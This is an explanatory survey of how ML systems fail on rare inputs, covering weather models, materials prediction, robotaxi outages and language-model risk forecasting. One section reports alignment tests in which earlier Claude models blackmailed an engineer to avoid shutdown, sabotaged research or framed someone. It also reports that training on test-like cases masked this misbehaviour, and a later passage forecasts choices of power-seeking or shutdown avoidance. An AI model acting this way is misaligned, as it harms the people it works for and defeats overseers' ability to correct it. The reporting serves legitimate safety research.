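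Holding out the hottest recorded days has the same weakness here as it had for derivative bounds, because the model that does best on those days may not do best on hotter ones. Suppose demand follows x² up to the highest recorded temperature, 1, and both models are trained on days below 0.6. At a temperature of 1, where the true value is 1, a ReLU network that continues the last slope predicts 0.84 and a tree predicts 0.36. The network is much closer, but if demand levels off above 1, a tree trained on the full record would predict it correctly.

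The zero coverage on yachts is enough to refute any general claim that conformal calibration makes tree-based intervals reliable outside the training range. The Gaussian process's full coverage on the ship's turbine does not establish that its intervals are generally reliable there, and that coverage disappeared when the kernel changed.

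## Experiments that keep the rare cases out of training

A model may fail on rare inputs because its training data lacked them, or because such inputs are hard to predict no matter what the training data contain. Researchers can separate the two explanations by training versions of a model on different data and giving them all the same test. Studies of storms and materials have removed groups of cases from the training data, and a study of language models has added them.

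### Cyclones removed from the weather record

FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead. It makes longer forecasts by using its own predictions as inputs. It is trained on data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network could learn from weak tropical cyclones how strong ones develop.

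Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre. In ERA5's tropics, pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly correspond to storms of Category 3 and above, and pressures below 970 hPa to Category 5, the strongest. Sun and colleagues made five training sets from the data for 1979–2015:

| Version | Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
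| Random | A quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About as good as the full version |
| No strong storms | All data with tropical pressures below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Barely go below 980 hPa |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | Data with such pressures in that basin | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| No strong North Atlantic storms | Data with such pressures in that basin | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

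They trained five networks on each training set from different random starting weights. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors. The test set was the 20 Category 5 storms in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023, and each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee in 2023. In almost all forecasts from the full and random versions, its central pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first. Sun and colleagues report in a summary of the work that the pressure in these forecasts stayed above 980 hPa, while the ERA5 value fell to 960 hPa. The error at the storm's peak was therefore at least 20 hPa, enough to make a Category 5 storm appear moderate.

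The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the version trained without strong storms had some skill for about a day, and then the forecast intensification slowed sharply. When they began a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, this version forecast a return towards the pressures in its training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

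Ordinary scores did not reveal this failure. Sun and colleagues' *Supporting Information* (2025) shows that the full, random and no-strong-storm versions had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather, the tracks of the Category 5 storms and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. The size of the training set can't explain the failure either, because the random version lost as much data as the version that failed.

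Sun and colleagues also checked a physical explanation. Around a real cyclone, the pressure gradient force roughly balances the Coriolis and centrifugal forces. Forecasts from the model trained without the rare cases broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, but forecasts from the full version broke it about as badly, so the imbalance cannot explain the difference between the two.

### Which features overlapped

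Deleting storms from the training data doesn't change the physical laws the atmosphere follows, so the experiment comes close to pure covariate shift. The training and test inputs overlapped in some features but not in others.

Every training set included storms outside the tropics, which often have central pressures below 988 hPa, but these storms did not help. In the tropics, wind speed rises steeply as pressure falls, because heat from condensing water drives the storm. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their low pressures often come with light winds. The training sets therefore included low pressures and strong winds separately, but not the combination found in a strong tropical cyclone.

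For the two versions that lacked strong storms in one basin, a strong storm there was new in location but not in structure. Both versions forecast intensification for every storm tested in their missing basin. The Western Pacific version did about as well as the full version on three of that basin's 13 storms. The inputs implicitly contain location, so a network could have tied strong storms to particular places and missed these. The result resembles the guarantee for sparse rules, in which irrelevant features may change freely as long as the relevant ones match.

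Both versions still did worse than the full one, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The Western Pacific accounts for about half of the removed data and the North Atlantic for only 9%. The North Atlantic result is also based on only four test storms.

In a second paper, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun and colleagues call this kind of transfer between regions translocation. They use it to explain how a newer model, GraphCast, forecast the 2024 Dubai rainstorm. The storm's rainfall was about twice the largest amount for that region in the model's training data, but similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

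The way Sun and colleagues removed the data may have contributed to the failure. FourCastNet's training uses two future time steps, so they also had to delete the two states before each strong storm. A storm just above 988 hPa therefore stayed in the training set only if its pressure did not fall below that limit within 12 hours. This would change only the inputs if the present state fully determined the next one. But FourCastNet receives only 20 variables, and two storms with similar values might develop differently. The remaining data would then contain too many storms that stopped intensifying near 988 hPa, and the network may have learned to predict that storms stop there.

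Reweighting could not have fixed the failed version, because its training set contained no strong tropical storms to weight. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating such storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data, which would supply examples that the record lacks. They caution that placing a simulated storm in a realistic global atmosphere is an unsolved problem.

### Newer weather models

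Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because its code was public and it took much less computing to train than later models. They expect other models to fail in the same way because those models learn similarly, but they did not test any. Their 25 networks all use the same architecture, with different training data and starting weights. The failure of one architecture refutes the idea that good global scores imply an ability to extrapolate, but it doesn't show that every architecture fails.

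In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) compare the result with an earlier one on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. Scher and Messori found in 2019 that a neural network trained on all of the motion could reproduce it almost perfectly, but when they removed any part from the training data, the network did very poorly on that part.

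Nobody appears to have repeated the cyclone experiment on a newer model. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) still lists retraining without the extremes as future work. Several tests of newer models have been published, but those models' training data include strong storms.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated three models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. One of them, FGN, forecast the storm's position better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 cyclones they scored from 2025. Its peak winds were too weak, but it reproduced the link between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the reference data. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how FGN would perform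 if its training data contained only weak cyclones.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object more directly to earlier evidence of failure. They find that several probabilistic models keep their advantage beyond local records, and they also point out a flaw in scoring single-valued forecasts only on events that turned out to be extreme. A model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, so even a perfect one will predict too low on days chosen because the outcome was high. This applies to FourCastNet's forecasts of Category 5 storms, and may be one reason why even the full version's forecasts were too weak. But it can't explain the gap between the versions, because all of them were tested on the same selected storms.

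Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) withheld the extremes and had a better outcome. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, they trained a generative model of rainfall over southeast Texas after removing 96 storm segments with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the first hours of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 continuations. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and peak intensity.

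The task was easier than Sun and colleagues' in one respect, because Tsao and colleagues instructed the model to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict one from the state of the atmosphere. The generated storms tended to be too wet. For Harvey, the median continuation brought 268 mm of rain in 24 hours to two Houston watersheds, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. The experiment suggests that a model can generate storms beyond its training data on request, which is useful for testing flood defences, but it isn't evidence that a model can warn of such storms.

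### Materials with an element missing

Retraining takes less compute for models that predict the properties of materials, so researchers can withhold many different groups. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. In each test, they trained a model without one group of materials, such as all compounds that contain iron or all crystals with cubic symmetry, and then tested it on that group. The models mainly predicted formation energy, which measures how stable a compound is relative to its elements. They used three databases and five kinds of model, so their conclusions depend less on one architecture than Sun and colleagues' do.

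The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average of the test values. On a database of about 146,000 materials, a graph neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left one element out of training, and boosted trees did so in 68%. When the tests left out one type of crystal symmetry, the graph network scored above 0.95 every time.

These scores are weaker evidence of extrapolation than they appear. Li and colleagues examined where the test materials lay in the models' representations and found that most of the tests used materials from regions that the training data covered well. The tests counted as out-of-distribution because a person had chosen a category to remove from training, but the models' representations separated that category from the others less sharply than the person did.

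Most of the models describe iron by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, not by its name, so iron resembles other metals that stayed in the training set. Removing cubic crystals also leaves many near-copies in the training set, since a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of another type. A language model that read element symbols as text had no such built-in similarity between elements. It performed worst in most of the element tests that Li and colleagues ran on it, despite good accuracy on a random split.

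Even a small dataset is enough for a model to generalise to a metal missing from training, if the structures are described suitably. Li and colleagues took about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper, and left one metal at a time out of training. Boosted trees scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on the omitted metal, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

The poor results came mainly from hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. When the graph network was trained without hydrogen compounds, it consistently overestimated their formation energies, and its R² was below zero. It still ranked them fairly well, with a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and true values. A simple linear correction could remove much of this error, but fitting one requires known formation energies for some hydrogen compounds.

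In the tests with poor results, most of the test materials lay outside the region the training data covered. In these tests, more training data or longer training improved the predictions only slightly, and sometimes made them worse. The two-rule argument gives a reason to expect little gain from extra examples of the same kind. Li and colleagues warn that relying on the easier tests leads people to overestimate both how well models generalise and how much models gain from more data.

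### What counts as outside

A common definition counts an input as outside the training data if it lies outside the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of training points. If temperature is the only input, the hull is the interval from the coldest to the hottest day in the training data. Prediction inside the hull is called interpolation, and prediction outside it is called extrapolation.

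This definition is uninformative when there are many features. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data.

For example, suppose each day has 100 independent features, all with a standard normal distribution. A new day lies about √100 = 10 from the centre. If we project every training day onto the line from the centre through the new day, each projection is a standard normal variable, which exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. Even among a billion training days, almost certainly none reaches as far along the line as the new day, so the new day is outside the hull. With one feature and ten years of independent training days, only about one new day in 1,800 would be outside.

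In both cases the new day comes from the same distribution as the training days, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the usual guarantees for learning without a shift apply. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even without a shift. A point's position outside the hull therefore doesn't indicate that the prediction there will be bad. Predictions inside the hull can also be bad. For example, if a record contains only cold and hot days, mild days lie inside its hull, although the record contains nothing like them.

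The theorems use the support of P instead of the hull. This avoids both problems in theory, but nobody can determine the support of a distribution with 100 features from a realistic sample.

One response is to look for a smaller set of features. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) examined the last hidden layer of typical networks and found that its activity varies in only a few dimensions. Most test points lie inside the hull of the training points in that reduced space, so by the same definition, networks that extrapolate in the space of their inputs are interpolating in the space they have learned. Bonnasse-Gahot adds that even there, being inside the hull does not seem to be the criterion that matters.

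Li and colleagues' results also depend on the choice of space. A new element is unlike anything in training if it is represented by its name, but it can be unremarkable if it is represented by its chemical properties. A learned representation can also drop a feature that made no difference in training, such as the utility's unused emergency scheme. The network's last layer would then represent the first day the scheme operated as an ordinary day.

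### Alignment training on different situations

A similar problem arises with language models, because their developers cannot list every situation in which people will use them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied how safety training affects the behaviour of the company's Claude models in situations unlike those the training covers.

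Their main tests place a model in a fictional dilemma where it acts on its own. In one, the model handles a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence of an affair it could use to blackmail him. Other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Earlier Claude models had sometimes taken these opportunities. Those models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools.

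Kutasov and colleagues think this gap in coverage was largely responsible. They suggest that when safety training covers too little, a model falls back on patterns from its initial training on general text, which includes science fiction about badly behaved AI. In support of this, they found that misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over the three kinds of test. A token is a word or part of a word.

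| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

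In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself. Training on the advice data still worked as well on the tests as training on the best test-like data, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits.

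A production model gave a similar result. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those dilemmas. A test no longer measures behaviour on unfamiliar inputs after a model has been trained on similar inputs. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

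Overlap accounts for part of this. The test-like data covered little beyond the tests, so good behaviour in the tests was weak evidence of good behaviour in the audits. But overlap cannot explain why the rate was 15% with one set of test-like data and 3% with another. Both sets contained the same kind of dilemma and showed the AI behaving well, but they differed in the reasons the AI gave. For the advice data, the quality of the answers also mattered. A model had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

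In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of these texts resembled the tests. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped slightly, even though no conversation required the model to use them.

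It is hard to say how far outside its training data a model had to go in any of these experiments. The two models that Kutasov and colleagues mainly used finished their initial training before Anthropic published the tests, so neither could have memorised them. But that training covered a vast range of text, presumably including many discussions of blackmail and ethics, so the advice data may have drawn on knowledge the models already had instead of teaching them something new. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the advice data work by teaching ethical reasoning, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain several of their findings.

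The result is also limited because the models all come from one company. They share much of their training and a carefully developed character, and the stories and documents may work partly by strengthening that character, so a model without such a character might respond differently. Anthropic's researchers also wrote the training data, the tests and the audits, so the same oversights may affect all three. Kutasov and colleagues say that other developers may get different results, because their starting models differ or undocumented details of the training matter. They applied the techniques to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but Anthropic changed other parts of the training over the same period.

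## Records of deployed systems meeting rare inputs

Deployed systems receive rare inputs even when nobody has planned a test, whereas experimenters choose which cases to withhold. A system's performance on these rare inputs can differ sharply from its average performance.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasts have an unusually complete field record because forecasters archive them and can compare each one with what happened. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere.

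For each point on a grid over land and each calendar month, one study found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017. A 2020 value beyond one of those limits counted as a record. With two readings a day, the year had about 179 million cases, including 162,751 heat records (about 0.09% of cases), 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Even if a model's average squared error were ten times as large on heat records as elsewhere, those records would contribute less than 1% of its total squared error.

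Over all cases, the AI models were more accurate than HRES at most lead times, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three AI models at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts. The pattern was the same in 2018.

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew much less than the AI models' for heat and wind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. If the cap were hard, so that forecasts could not exceed the old record, the forecast for a day 3 °C above that record would be at least 3 °C too low.

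However, errors can grow in this way even if nothing caps the forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that when forecasts of the average, like these, are scored only on extreme outcomes, the resulting bias can grow as the outcomes get more extreme. Suppose that on certain days the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution centred on the old record, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The perfect forecast of the average is then the old record. It is 0.8 °C too low, on average, on the days that break the record, 1.5 °C too low on those that break it by at least 1 °C, and 2.4 °C too low on those that break it by at least 2 °C.

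HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it predicts extremes more often, including many that don't happen. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of mistake for records in 2022. (Zhang also led the earlier study.) These are their figures for heat, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

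| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally ranked first on a score that used only the records that occurred and so left out false alarms. On a second score, which also counted false alarms, HRES did much worse than the AI models at longer lead times. But the second score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. A utility that loses far more from an unforeseen heatwave than from an unnecessary precaution might reasonably prefer HRES.

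Biegert and colleagues also compared how much information the forecasts contain about extremes after systematic errors are removed, and the models scored similarly. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) cautions that such a score measures only potential performance. A forecaster would have to make the corrections in advance to benefit from them.

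### Newer weather models that forecast probabilities

Zhang and colleagues expected AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, since they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 tested such models on 2022 weather and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models with a physics-based ensemble on record heat. At three days ahead, the AI models scored 24% and 21% better at forecasting whether a record would be broken. The observed temperature was above every member of the physics-based ensemble for 39–45% of the records, depending on the lead time, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based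 figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble still scored worse than the AI models at forecasting records. The gap was narrower at 5,778 weather stations, where 62–63% of records exceeded the whole physics-based ensemble and 50–52% exceeded the AI ensembles.

Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the old records, measuring the distance in standard deviations of the monthly extremes. In two-day forecasts of heat, four AI models scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. But only 28 cases that year were so extreme, and some of them may belong to the same heatwave. At two standard deviations, all of the improvement for three models, and almost all of it for the fourth, came from cases where no such heat occurred. The physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened.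 On the 28 cases where it did happen, WeatherNext 2, a leading AI model, had an 18% larger error than the physics-based ensemble.

Results for wind were mixed. In ten-day forecasts of winds two standard deviations beyond the record, one AI model still outperformed the physics-based ensemble and two were about 5% worse. The smallest model was worse than the ensemble at every lead time and every distance beyond the record.

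It is also uncertain which records were broken. For 2022, ERA5 contains about 623,000 record-heat cases and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues found that their AI models clearly outperformed the physics-based ensemble when they scored forecasts against the operational analysis. Against ERA5, the results were inconsistent, and the ensemble predicted records better at some lead times.

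The laws of physics did not change between the training and test years, as covariate shift requires, but a record is defined by the outcome rather than the input, which here is the state of the atmosphere days earlier. An unfamiliar state is neither necessary nor sufficient for a record, so poor forecasts of records are not a clear case of covariate shift. A local record can also resemble training data from other regions, as the Dubai rainstorm did. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation, which the withheld-cyclone experiment tested more directly. Even with any such limits, the AI forecasts of record heat in 2022 were no worse overall than the physics-based ones.

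### How many miles show one severe crash

Severe crashes are much rarer in driving data than heat records are in weather data. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) call the resulting problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous situations are so rare, and driving is so varied, that most data contain very little information about them. The problem gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

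Liu and Feng estimated in a 2022 preprint that a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would average one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The self-driving systems being tested in California in 2021 disengaged about once every 50,000 miles, or 2,000 times as often.

Driving 100 million miles without a fatal crash is not enough to show that a fleet is as safe as human drivers. At the human rate of about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the fleet would have a 37% chance of having none over that distance. It must drive about 300 million miles to reduce that chance to 5%. Estimating its rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 fatal crashes, or 10 billion miles at the human rate. If 2,500 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they will take a little over two years to drive 300 million miles and 73 years to drive 10 billion. The software will change many times in that period, so the early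 miles will be weaker evidence about the latest version. Counting minor crashes would produce an estimate sooner, but only if they are a good guide to fatal ones.

Rarity also slows learning. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters using a gradient averaged over many examples. Suppose dangerous situations make up a share 10^(−r) of the examples, and the rest, ordinary driving, add only noise to this average. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the gradient is then at least 10^r times what it would be without that noise. If one example in a million is dangerous, r is 6, and an equally precise gradient requires at least a million times as many examples.

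The proof assumes that gradients are about as large in dangerous situations as in ordinary ones, which Liu and Feng consider roughly true early in training. In practice, a car also learns a good deal from ordinary driving, so a factor of a million is an extreme case. The result still supports Liu and Feng's recommendation to concentrate training on dangerous situations, although they note that such situations are hard to define and identify.

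Even when the training and test miles come from the same distribution, the car's safety depends on a tiny fraction of them. If we judge the car only on the dangerous one-millionth of miles, the density ratio on those miles is a million, so a hundred million training miles have an effective sample size of 100.

### Robotaxis in unusual conditions

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, about a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights, some of them in the middle of intersections. Waymo had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). The company suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

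During an outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis encountered a rare input, dark traffic lights, for which they had instructions. According to Waymo, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

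This kind of failure can appear suddenly. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait when 20 requests arrive each minute. At 45 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first.

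If Waymo's account is right, the backup failed mainly because too many cars requested help at the same time, rather than because of covariate shift. Requesting help is a form of abstention. The theorems on target error treat each input separately, so they imply that a model that handles one dark traffic light correctly also handles a thousand. But in San Francisco, the outcome at one light depended on how many other cars were requesting help. Even thorough tests of one car at one dark light would have missed this.

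Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city-wide gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled traffic lights. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that because the cars had responded wrongly to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup for remote staff. Two California regulators said they were looking into the incident.

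During the 4 July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. The immediate cause was empty batteries, though better traffic predictions might have helped. That November, several Waymo cars in the city caused traffic jams during a storm because they could not get through flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

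The flood is a better candidate for covariate shift, since water changes how a road looks and hides its surface. But a car that stops at deep water may have judged the road correctly and had no way around. An investigator would need the cars' logs to tell which explanation is right. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) adds that state regulators had barred the fleet from California's freeways the day before, after a series of safety incidents.

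We can learn little from these episodes about how often robotaxis crash. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 2,100 accidents of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 accidents of human-driven ones. In most similar situations, vehicles with automated driving were less likely to have an accident. The exceptions were driving at dawn or dusk and turning, according to *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025). Neither is rare, so an automated car can do worse than a human in common situations too. The 2024 comparison uses data on accidents, not on miles driven without one, and it predates the fleets of 2025 and 2026.

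A good crash record doesn't show that a fleet can cope with a blackout, because a stationary car that blocks an ambulance may never appear in crash statistics. One severe event can also outweigh a long record of ordinary trips. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations.

### Rare outputs of language models

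Language models handle far more inputs than anyone can test. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million. A billion queries will produce about 1,000 harmful answers, but a test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing any. A developer would need to test about 3 million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A perfect score on 10,000 test queries is weak evidence that a system will be safe over a billion queries. With 95% confidence, the score rules out only failure rates above about one in 3,300. At that rate, the system would give about 300,000 harmful answers.

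Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small test by measuring how close each query comes to producing a failure. A language model's answers vary randomly, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a given query does so. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate p for every test query, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
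2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
3. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line amounts to assuming an exponential tail for the scores, the γ = 0 case in extreme-value theory, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have p above 0.03%, the top 0.1% have p above 1.8%, and no query elicits the behaviour as often as one time in ten. From the first threshold to the second, −log p halves from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 queries will elicit the behaviour about 14% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 37%.

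Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low can make a developer overconfident. The method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

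The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same set of forecasts as the 28% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average, also averaged in orders of magnitude. The absolute errors were small because most of the probabilities were tiny.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a more realistic but smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

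They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, under system prompts that gave it different jobs and personalities. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Forecasts matter most when no test prompt makes the bad option the more likely choice. In those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller.

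A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk. When they used 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number, so it does not address covariate shift. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may apply it in new settings. They checked the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line over six factors of ten instead of three.

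### Unknown denominators and missing cases

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of cases, which field reports often lack. Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings can't be converted to a success rate without the number of failed attempts. A user who posts a chatbot's harmful answer rarely knows how many similar queries received harmless ones. Weather forecasting is an exception because researchers can count every case in the archive, though the number of records still depends on which dataset they treat as the truth.

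Selective reporting can bias the record in either direction. People film a robotaxi that blocks an intersection but not one that drives through it. Operators have the most detailed data, but they also have an interest in how the public interprets them. Many failures also go unnoticed, such as when a reader believes a wrong answer.

Operators can also keep rare inputs out of the record. When Waymo suspends its service in a storm, its cars stop adding miles in the worst conditions. This may well be the safest decision, but the fleet's crash rate then mostly reflects better weather and would be a poor guide to what would happen if the cars kept driving.

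Finally, nobody controls which rare inputs arrive, or how many. The 28 most extreme heat cases of 2022 may come from only a few heatwaves, and thousands of dark traffic lights came from one fire. Cases from the same event are not independent, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent cases would. Waiting for more cases doesn't fully solve the problem, because the systems keep changing. By the next large power cut, Waymo's cars will be running different software, so the failure of December 2025 will be only indirect evidence of how they will behave.
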